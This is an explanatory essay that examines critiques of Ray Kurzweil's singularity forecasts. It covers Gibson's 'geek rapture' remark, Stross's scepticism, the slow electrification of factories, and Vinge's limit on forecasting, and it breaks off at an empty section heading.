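# The Singularity as "Geek Rapture": Objections to Kurzweil's Merger of Humans and Machines

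## What Kurzweil predicts and what his critics dispute

The technological singularity is a predicted period when greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast that it permanently transforms human life. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people will have merged with machine intelligence by 2045. Some critics think the forecast resembles a religious story more than a scientific one. They call it "the geek rapture", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of days.

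Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. Time (2011) recounts that in 1965, at seventeen, he appeared on an American game show with a piano piece that his home-built computer had composed. He later built the first machine that reads print aloud for blind people, and he worked on music synthesizers and speech recognition. Even a good invention can fail if it is released too early, so around 1980 he began plotting how quickly technology improved to time his own products, and his forecasts grew out of those plots.

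### The forecast, in 2005 and in 2024

Kurzweil's measure of human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He first gave 2029 as the date for a machine to pass it in 1999, and repeated the prediction in his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The test is harder to pass than "human-level" suggests. As Kurzweil points out in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), a machine that matched people even at the things machines do worst would far surpass them at most other things, and it would have to hide this to pass.

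Kurzweil expects a direct link in the 2030s between the brain and the cloud, meaning computers that people reach over the internet. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he explained that devices the size of blood cells, which he elsewhere calls nanobots, would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it to those computers. He estimates that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, holds about 300 million pattern recognizers, and the link would let a person use more of them in the cloud.

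Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 the non-biological share of human thinking will be so large that he calls the change a singularity. Both books place this in a history of six "epochs" that starts with physics and chemistry and continues through life, brains and technology. People and machines merge in the fifth epoch, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads until it fills the universe. Williams's 2011 review, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes Kurzweil on a universe that has woken up in this way: "That's about as close to God as I can imagine."

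Kurzweil kept both dates in the second book, published nineteen years after the first. "I'm sticking with that prediction," he said of 2045 in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). In 2005 he expected the software for human-level AI to come from reverse engineering the brain, that is, scanning it in detail and working out its methods. In 2024 he pointed to large language models such as GPT-4 as steps on the way. He also changed how long the computing power that a dollar buys takes to double, from about a year in the earlier book to about sixteen months in the later one. Over the forty years from 2005 to 2045, that means thirty doublings instead of forty, or about a thousand times less computing power per dollar. He still writes that the world has "kept on schedule".

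*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs the arithmetic behind the 2045 date from Kurzweil's earlier book. Kurzweil assumes that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will roughly match the computing capacity of the human race. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new machines will exceed that capacity a billion times over. Kurzweil holds that the change will be profound enough to call a singularity in the mid-2040s, but not in the early 2030s. AI Impacts questions this distinction, because a world that builds the equivalent of all human thought every year already sounds thoroughly disrupted. Nothing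 in the growth curve singles out 2045, so the date depends on Kurzweil's judgement of how much change is enough.

Kurzweil's figures for the growth of intelligence measure different things, so the change from a billionfold in 2005 to a millionfold now does not necessarily mean that he is promising less. In a Q&A he published alongside *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of the day. That figure compares one year's machines with all of humanity and does not measure the gain to any single mind. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he applied the billionfold to the whole "human/machine civilization". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes another version, in which people multiply their own "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, people extend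 their minds "many millions-fold".

The 2005 and 2024 figures could both be right. But if capacities add up, a millionfold gain for every living person makes the human race only a million times more capable. Nearly all of a billionfold increase would then, awkwardly, be in machines that had not merged with anyone.

### The law behind the dates

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he describes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004). According to this law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which people or nature use to create the next stage, so each stage goes faster than the last. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new chips. Kurzweil claims the result is exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate.

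People misjudge exponential growth, which Kurzweil illustrated in 2005 with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. For months they cover less than one percent of the water and the owner sees no reason to worry, then seven more doublings cover the whole lake. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, however, and Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor.

Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. Kurzweil had already answered this objection in 2005. He argued that total progress can be predicted even though single projects can't, just as physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very well but not the path of any one molecule. The analogy depends on how strong the evidence for his law is. Physicists have tested the gas laws many times, while Kurzweil relies on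 a set of historical curves, above all his 2005 chart of accelerating change.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology borrowed the word for several different ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted into three schools.

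Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose members hold that technology improves along smooth curves and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when machines will cross a given threshold. Kurzweil adds the prediction that people will merge with machines.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a different idea, the intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Unlike Kurzweil's prediction, his argument doesn't rely on a chart of past progress, set a date, or involve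 humans merging with machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave "singularity" a third sense in the 1980s and in a 1993 paper. He used it to mean a limit on prediction, because people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Good had already acknowledged this difficulty when he wrote of the machines that his machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

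Yudkowsky argues that these ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to describe 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive, which Vinge denied. The forecaster also assumes that such minds would keep improving chips at the human pace, but Good's argument implies that they would go much faster.

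For the same reason, an objection to one idea may not apply to the others. If the price of computing stopped falling next year, Kurzweil's dates would lose their support, but Good's argument would be unaffected because it doesn't involve prices. If machines could improve their own designs only a little before further gains became too hard, Good's explosion would not happen, but decades of steady progress, including brain implants, would still be possible. And if forecasters could say useful things about minds cleverer than their own, that would count against Vinge and help Kurzweil, who describes life after 2045 in some detail.

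Kurzweil has mixed these ideas. In his 2005 questions and answers, he called the merger "just the precursor" and said that the singularity would come when machine intelligence redesigned itself too fast for unenhanced people to follow, which is close to Good's idea. In a softer version of Vinge's idea, he then compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he instead identifies the singularity with the merger. People expand their minds by joining them to AI, he writes, and "this event is what I mean by the Singularity".

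### Three things called merger

"Merger" is an equally loose term. In its weakest sense it covers any tool that people think with. Kurzweil told Fortune that a child in Africa with a smartphone can reach all of human knowledge, and that such tools are already "brain extenders", although most have no physical connection to the brain. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, which describes the present and isn't a forecast.

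The brain link Kurzweil predicts for the 2030s is a much larger claim. When the host of Science Friday asked about it, he again used the example of the phone, saying that people claim they would never accept such a link, but twenty years ago they didn't expect to carry phones everywhere either. That is a fair point about how quickly people adopt useful devices, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can build a safe connection to millions of brain cells. People can also put a phone away, which they couldn't do with a swarm of nanobots.

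Uploading, a further step, means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In Kurzweil's 2005 version, billions of nanobots in the brain's smallest blood vessels would scan it from inside, and engineers would use the scan to re-create it in a faster material. He regards himself as a pattern that persists through time, so in his view a faithful copy would preserve what matters. Many philosophers would not accept that, and their doubts apply far more to uploading than to a phone or a medical implant. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, Kurzweil also expects a more modest kind of copy by the end of this decade, when software will imitate particular people from the messages, photographs and videos they have left online. He calls such a copy "You 2". It requires no access to the brain, and it may be only a good impression of someone.

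Kurzweil mostly describes a gradual merger, though critics often speak of a sudden one. He told WNYC Studios that the non-biological portion of human intelligence would come to predominate "over time". In his 2024 book, that portion already has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the cloud link arrives, and it keeps growing until 2045. A person living through this would notice a long series of upgrades.

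Still, critics who describe the singularity as sudden have some basis in Kurzweil's own writing. In 2005 he wrote that growth would become nearly vertical and that, to people with today's minds, the singularity would appear as "an acute and abrupt break in the continuity of progress". On the same page he denied that there would be a break in the mathematical sense. He also gave the singularity a single date, which most readers will remember.

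### The rapture and the objections

Some Christians, many of them American evangelicals, believe in the rapture, an event in which Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before or at the end of the world. In the most familiar version, it happens in an instant, and those left behind face a period of great suffering.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in a 1998 Ken MacLeod novel, and in 2011 Time reported that many people thought the singularity was a Silicon Valley version of the evangelical story. Yudkowsky listed "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of the word, one that people make up after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, and complained that it contains none of the three actual theses. He has a point, since a resemblance to religion does not make a forecast false, but the resemblance may be a reason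 to look harder at how the forecaster reached it.

Among Kurzweil's critics, the novelist William Gibson represents gradualism, the view that technology changes life in many small steps that people absorb as they come. Vinge's limit on prediction, if it holds, undermines any confident account of what follows superhuman intelligence. Critics of the 2005 chart say its smooth acceleration reflects which events were chosen for it. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interpreted the singularity as a form of apocalyptic belief, and in 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the brain is too complex for science to master on Kurzweil's schedule. Kurzweil says his predictions have been 86 percent accurate, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, some independent checks put the figure much lower. Engineers can ask how present-day implants would lead to nanobots, and philosophers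 can ask whether a merged person would still be the same person. Since 2025 there has also been a dispute with people who say the singularity has already begun.

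## William Gibson calls it the geek rapture (2011)

The novelist William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story and later wrote the science fiction classic *Neuromancer*. On 16 October 2011 he spoke with Bill Savage of Northwestern University at the Chicago Humanities Festival. The A.V. Club's *William Gibson* lists the talk as "Technology's Tomorrow". Leitko (2011) covered it for the Washington Post in *William Gibson on real vs. virtual and singularity* and reported that Gibson called the singularity "the geek rapture". Leitko took the singularity to mean that people and machines will merge "in some kind of climax", and Gibson seems to have been mocking that climax.

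Gibson said the biggest changes will reach people gradually, the way Walkmans turned into iPods and then iPhones. He also said there will be no "future", because things are changing too quickly. By comparing the singularity to the rapture, he implied that people believe in the singularity out of something like religious hope.

Change can be gradual and still too quick to follow if the steps are small but come close together. Sony sold the first Walkman in 1979, and Apple introduced the iPod in 2001 and the iPhone in 2007. A person who bought all three would have got used to each within days, but over those 28 years they would have gone from a cassette player to a pocket computer with a camera and internet access.

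Gibson's remark about the future exists in two versions. In Leitko's, life will just get "stranger and stranger", and people will always meet the strangeness in the present moment. In Adcox's *Select Quotes from the William Gibson Talk at the Chicago Humanities Festival*, Gibson says of the future that "things are happening too fast for us to afford one". He appears to mean that people can picture a future only if the present stays stable long enough for them to extrapolate from it. This is oddly close to Vinge's view that people would lose sight of what comes next, but Vinge attributed that to the arrival of minds greater than ours, which Gibson's explanation doesn't require.

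Gibson's other remarks that evening suggest how a large change could pass unnoticed. He expected people to stop talking about the internet because, in Adcox's transcription, "it will have colonized everything". He thought later generations would find it odd that people once separated the real from the virtual, much as people now find it odd that Victorians avoided mentioning sex. If he is right, people stop talking about a change at about the time it is complete, and those born afterwards have nothing to compare it with.

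Gibson was repeating a joke that was then thirteen years old, and neither Leitko nor Adcox reports any argument from him for the comparison with religion.

### Where the joke came from

A character in *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, uses the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". In the book, part of humanity has uploaded itself, and the heroine belongs to a force that opposes these former humans. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, loved the novel but could not decide whether the heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

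Her guilt depends partly on whether the uploaded minds are conscious, and in the novel they are. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, told people who quoted the phrase as a put-down that "the nerds in the book turned out to be *right*." The first of them went mad and the heroine destroyed their saner descendants, but MacLeod's character was still mocking something that had happened. Sullivan also thought the joke suited only the most extreme version of the singularity, which he called the "Technorapture", where everyone on Earth is uploaded within hours. He argued that the more sensible idea underneath is that brains and bodies are machines that people will learn to understand and improve.

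The phrase reached engineers in June 2008, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity. The opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, mentioned the nickname "the rapture of the geeks" and gave the reasoning behind it. People have always wanted to escape death, the editor wrote, and believers in the singularity predict enormous advances in a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves might live forever. In the same report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong" and warned that its boldness tends to make people less likely to doubt it.

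That is a charge of bias, which we can partly check against the dates. Kurzweil will be about 97 in 2045, so his hope of seeing the singularity depends on the medical progress he also predicts. The charge doesn't address much of the underlying idea. The same editorial accepts that the brain is a kind of computer and that engineers will eventually re-create consciousness in a machine, and objects mainly to the timetable. A conscious computer 400 years from now would be just as remarkable, but it would come too late to help anyone who is afraid of dying today.

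In 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the joke as the title of a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. A billion people remain on Earth and the rest have moved into "the cloud", a swarm of computers built from dismantled moons and planets. The hero is a Welsh potter who hates technology. His parents have left him behind, and he must later plead before a galactic court that is considering whether to wipe out the people who kept their bodies. Reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pawel Frelik noted that Doctorow and Stross use the phrase as dismissively as MacLeod had. In both books, though, the rapture has taken place.

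### Stross against the singularity

Readers of Stross's earlier novel *Accelerando* often assumed that he believed in all this. He corrected them in June 2011, four months before Gibson's talk, in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011), which he sums up as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He admits that he can't prove any of it impossible and argues only that it is unlikely.

Stross starts with superintelligent machines, which he says would require engineers to build a human-equivalent AI first. Human intelligence is a product of human bodies that evolved to survive. Companies want useful work from a machine, so engineers will leave out boredom, the need for sleep and plans of its own. Stross adds that shutting down a conscious program might count as murder, which could lead governments to restrict the research. He instead imagines an AI with no separate self to protect, which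 would treat its owner's needs as its own and have no more reason to improve itself than a person's right hand has.

Gibson is less sceptical about uploading, which he thinks may be possible. But he expects a fierce religious conflict over it, because a working upload would suggest that there is no immortal soul. He also suspects that the body would be the hard part, since human minds evolved to live in one, in a natural environment. Finally, he dismisses as untestable the idea that people already live in a computer simulation, though that idea has little to do with Kurzweil.

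Stross expects "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence "of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted this passage. Stross goes further than Gibson did in Chicago. Gibson allowed for enormous change and denied only that it would come all at once, while Stross rules out a runaway growth of machine intelligence at any speed.

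Stross's argument is weakest where it predicts what people will want to build. One reader replied beneath the essay that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-willed AI tomorrow if they could. One well-funded group would be enough, and several companies have since made human-level AI their declared goal. Another reader objected that Stross had considered only AI modelled on people. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is very good at designing machines, but that machine need not resemble a person in any other way. Stross also doesn't discuss linking a living brain to a computer, the form of merger that Kurzweil expects first.

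### Why factories took forty years to change

Gibson's Walkman example shows only how people get used to gadgets. Economic historians have better evidence that change is slow. They have found that a new technology often has little effect until people have rebuilt many other things around it.

According to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David sought an explanation by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, because factories had also been slow to benefit from electricity.

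Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant.

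Thomas Edison began to sell electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. By 1889 electric motors made up only about a quarter of one percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Most owners who bought one put it where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else. In 1895 a visitor to a Connecticut textile mill found a single motor driving 1,200 looms through the usual shafts and belts.

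During the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Managers could then stop one department while the others kept working, or put machines that did related jobs together. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to drive with belts from one main shaft.

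A few manufacturers went further and fitted a motor to every machine, which engineers call unit drive. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines. A motor driving a group of machines only had to handle their average load, because they rarely all ran at full power together, but a machine with its own motor needed one large enough for its heaviest job. With unit drive, the total motor capacity a factory had to buy was often five to seven times greater.

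The energy that unit drive saved hardly mattered, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. The large gains came from freeing the space the shafts had occupied. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and lift materials with overhead cranes. Devine quotes a professor who summarized factory reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

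The advantages were public knowledge by 1901, yet most factories did not have them until the 1920s. Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of drive capacity in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, electricity passed 50 percent only around 1919 and approached 80 percent in 1929. They attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked, since it did not pay to scrap a serviceable plant. After 1914–1917 the price of electricity from the regional utilities fell substantially. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and wages rose sharply. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms had both the money and the reason to build electric factories from scratch. One shoe factory in Maine still kept its line shafts until 1962.

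This history is a problem for Kurzweil's dates. He derives 2045 from the price of computing, but factory owners were waiting for several things besides a lower price. A computer could match the human brain and still take decades to transform daily life, because people would first have to change their workplaces, laws and habits. A defender could reply that people had to redesign the factories of the 1920s themselves, whereas intelligent machines could do much of the redesigning. That might well shorten the delay, but the owner of a sound building would still have little reason to tear it down.

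The same history also shows that gradual change need not be steady. For about three decades before 1919, output in American manufacturing grew less than one percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than five percent a year, and growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries. David and Wright call this a "remarkable discontinuity". Someone judging electricity in 1915 by its record so far would have concluded that it was a minor improvement.

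### What gradual change can add up to

Gibson was describing how change will feel, and a large change can feel gradual at every step. Suppose the pace of technical progress doubles every ten years. It then rises by about seven percent a year, which hardly anyone would notice. After a century the pace is about a thousand times what it was, and the total comes to nearly 15,000 years of progress at the original rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil making a claim of about this size, that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress. He may be badly wrong, but the lack of a noticeable jolt is not evidence against him.

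Willison (2023) reproduces a comment in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth points out that novelists have written for decades about life after superintelligent machines appear. As far as he knows, none of them realized that there would almost surely be an earlier period when machines are very slightly intelligent and millions of people use them at almost no cost. Knuth isn't predicting a singularity, and he prefers to leave the research to others. But his comment shows that someone can expect machine intelligence to develop gradually and still leave open what it leads to.

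Gradualism is therefore a much stronger objection to the idea that a single day will divide history in two than to the claim that people in 2045 will live very differently from people in 2005.

### The replies

Nine days after Gibson's talk, a writer using the name Singularity Utopia published an angry response on Singularity Weblog. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011) argues that the rapture is an act of God, while the singularity depends on human skill in science and technology. The writer says critics conclude that both are religions because both promise a wonderful future, and that by the same logic a cheetah would be a car because both are fast.

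The logic is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that the joke is not a proof. But most people who make the joke suspect that Kurzweil and his followers believe in the date because they want to. They aren't claiming that he believes in God, and the response does little to remove their suspicion. Its author looks forward to immortality and free travel to any planet and calls the idea one "based wholly on logic and rationality", but offers no evidence that any of it will happen. The author also doesn't answer Gibson's more serious claim, that change will be gradual.

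The novelist Rudy Rucker had already told io9, in *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, that the phrase is "a defensive move". He explained that people who feel that others are forcing the singularity on them comfort themselves by treating its supporters as misfits who hope the end of the world will finally give them a chance. Rucker used to mock the singularity himself, but he changed his mind after reading *Accelerando*, because Stross had shown him how many stories a writer could set in such a world.

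Rucker may be right about why people laugh, but he, like the IEEE Spectrum editorial, is explaining an opinion by its motives. The forecast could be true or false whether or not believers fear death or critics fear change. The editorial's version is somewhat more useful, because a fear of death would push forecasters towards dates that are too early. Rucker's conversion has little bearing on the forecast, since a good setting for a novel need not be a likely future.

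Kurzweil's best answer to Gibson is that they agree about continuity, since Kurzweil also mostly describes a gradual merger. Even a critic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes Kurzweil's view in *The Singularity Is Far* as "a steady march of progress interrupted by occasional hiccups". Aaronson instead sees a few fragile victories that human stupidity and greed could undo at any time, as happened to many ancient civilizations. His objection also applies to Gibson's line from the Walkman to the iPhone, which includes only advances.

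Kurzweil cannot so easily accept Gibson's other remark, that things are changing too quickly for there to be a future. If the world changes too fast for anyone to picture what comes next, Kurzweil's descriptions of life after 2045 are worth little, even if computing keeps getting cheaper on schedule. The remark also weakens Gibson's own case, because if he can't picture the future, he has little basis for ruling out a climax in it.

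## Vernor Vinge and the limit of forecasting (1993)

Eighteen years before Gibson's passing remark about the future, Vernor Vinge had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

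Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Engineers could build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network could "wake up" together with its users. The link between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists could find ways to improve the brain. Kurzweil's merger depends on the close link between people and computers, which Vinge treated as a form of "intelligence amplification". He thought amplification was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

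Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in about four years. He named calendar years because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe. If so, the machines of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak, a gap that would take about fifty years to close at one doubling every eighteen months. Vinge thought hardware progress might level off long before that, in which case the singularity might never come.

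### The wall across the future

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers noticed the problem first because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. More and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". A writer might, for example, set a novel among human colonies on other planets. By the time people can build those colonies, they may also have built minds greater than their own, and the writer doesn't know what such minds would want or whether they would bother with colonies.

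Vinge doesn't lay the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this. Anyone who forecasts a society relies on a model of how its people, companies and governments will behave. The model works because the forecaster has the same sort of mind as those people and can study a long record of what they did. If agents much cleverer than any human start to make the important decisions, they will find options that the forecaster can't think of, since a forecaster who could think of them all would be as clever as they are. The old model will then fail. Vinge calls this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

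Vinge's limit on forecasting comes from "strong superhumanity", a mind that can do things no human could do in any amount of time. A human-like mind that only runs faster, which he called "weak superhumanity", would not create that limit. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Kurzweil's forecast combines a direction (technology is leading to minds greater than ours), a date, and a description of life afterwards. Vinge's argument counts only against the description. Someone could be certain that life after such minds appear is unpredictable and still have no idea whether they will appear in 2030 or 2300.

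### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil must still either give up his account of life after 2045 or deny that the singularity limits forecasting and stop comparing it to the edge of a black hole.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, answered that even today's brains have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about what follows the Singularity. He admitted that he had struggled to look past the horizon when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but said that another twenty years of thought had changed his mind. He also argued that the break would look abrupt to today's minds, but that people will not keep those minds because they will become vastly smarter as they merge with their technology.

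Even if merging with machines makes people in 2045 clever enough to follow events as they happen, it could not have helped Kurzweil, who wrote his descriptions decades earlier with an ordinary brain. In *The Technological Singularity*, a set of notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) mentioned the hope that people who kept getting smarter might find the singularity "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". He also said that no one yet knew any more about the world after the singularity.

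The appeal to abstraction is better, but it covers less than Kurzweil needs. In the 2001 essay he predicted that most human experience will move into virtual reality, and that superhuman intelligences will seem to biological people like "their transcendent servants". That is a forecast of what much cleverer minds will choose to do. Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects these minds to derive from human ones and carry on human civilization. But humans and chimpanzees also share an origin, and Vinge used chimpanzees to argue the opposite, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are tools of chimpanzees. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil also wrote that merged people will think "in ways we can scarcely even contemplate today", which makes it hard to see how he can know what they will do.

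### Thirteen comments on Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea properly examined. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to each comment, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, whose members were mostly technological optimists.

Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind. These commentators mostly accepted that one could, but disputed the limit he placed on forecasting. Hanson challenged a comparison between people trying to understand posthumans and goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and several sciences of the mind, so someone could explain a cleverer mind to them at least in outline.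 He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. In 1995 he had told Wired, in an interview that Elon University quotes, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Now he said that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a "mild form" of it, in which progress among superhumans would be different in kind and less knowable than past progress. The mild form is much easier to believe, and it weakens Kurzweil's case much less, because he can admit that he knows little about 2045 and still claim to know something.

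What he could hope to see is mostly constraints. A weak chess player can't say which moves a champion will make, but knows that her bishops will stay on their diagonals and that she will probably win. Several commentators proposed constraints of this sort for superhuman minds:

- **Physics.** The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the theory of relativity very probably rules out signals faster than light, for any mind at all. In 1982 physicists also proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that had been available since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future machines long before anyone builds the machines.
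- **Cost.** The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations.
- **Competition.** Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, expected economics to predict some of the behaviour of several competing superintelligences, although he suspected that there might be only one.

Finney (1998), a participant in the email debate, added that even ants successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour. Hanson later tried the method with an economic forecast of life after the singularity. He reports that Vinge praised the forecast's "spectacular insights" but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks into the latter part".

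Constraints mostly help a forecaster rule things out. The speed of light and the price of computing may limit what people can do in 2050, but nobody could infer from them that most people will spend their time in virtual reality. Kurzweil confidently predicts such details of daily life, and even the mild form of Vinge's argument remains a strong objection to those predictions.

Bostrom also objected to the strong claim because, if people can know nothing about life after the singularity, they have no reason to try to make it go well, since they can't tell what any action will lead to. This doesn't prove the claim false, but anyone who accepts the claim must accept that consequence too. Vinge himself didn't act as if the claim were true. He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

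### Resistance and speed

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected on mathematical grounds that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly. He gave no equation, but a small example shows what he meant.

Let x be the level of technology, starting at 1 and growing by x²/100 a year. The percentage growth rate is then x percent, so the rate rises with x. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The level reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5, and the formula gives infinity at year 100. If a resistance subtracts x³/100,000 a year, it removes only a thousandth of the growth at the start, too little to notice. But the resistance increases faster than the growth and cancels it completely at x = 1,000, so the level never goes higher.

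Vinge agreed at once and said that his singularity had never implied that anything becomes infinite. Agreeing did not weaken his argument, because in the example with resistance, technology still goes from about 10 to nearly 1,000 between year 90 and year 101, and a change that large could make forecasting impossible. Kurzweil's exponential growth never reaches infinity either, so resistance would undermine his forecast only if it stopped the growth well before 2045.

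Other commentators questioned how fast the change would be. Hanson noted that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder than the last. He wrote that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with enormous gains in intelligence spread over years, decades or even centuries. These objections concern timing and apply to Kurzweil as well as Vinge.

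Vinge offered little defence of his timing and argued mainly by analogy. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection by testing ideas in their heads, he argued, and superhuman minds would do this even faster. Hanson complained that most people would accept such changes over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years, and that admitting the transition could be slower was no substitute for analysis. Vinge kept to his view. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him in 2008 on an experiment that transforms the world in "a matter of hours", an idea he again supported partly by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals.

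Vinge's replies also contain a better objection to Kurzweil than most of Kurzweil's critics made. Vinge imagined historians in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come. They might cite what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If computing power doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in what computers can do. Human-level AI could then arrive decades later than Kurzweil predicted, even if his price curve held exactly.

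Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true. He would bet on it if programmers went on specifying every step of very large systems, but he would expect a singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Engineers now train large language models on data instead of writing out their rules, an approach closer to the biological methods.

On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked the possibilities. He put a very rapid takeoff through networks of many small computers first, and no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He ranked intelligence amplification, the nearest thing on his list to Kurzweil's merger, below both. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

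### From unpredictable to inevitable

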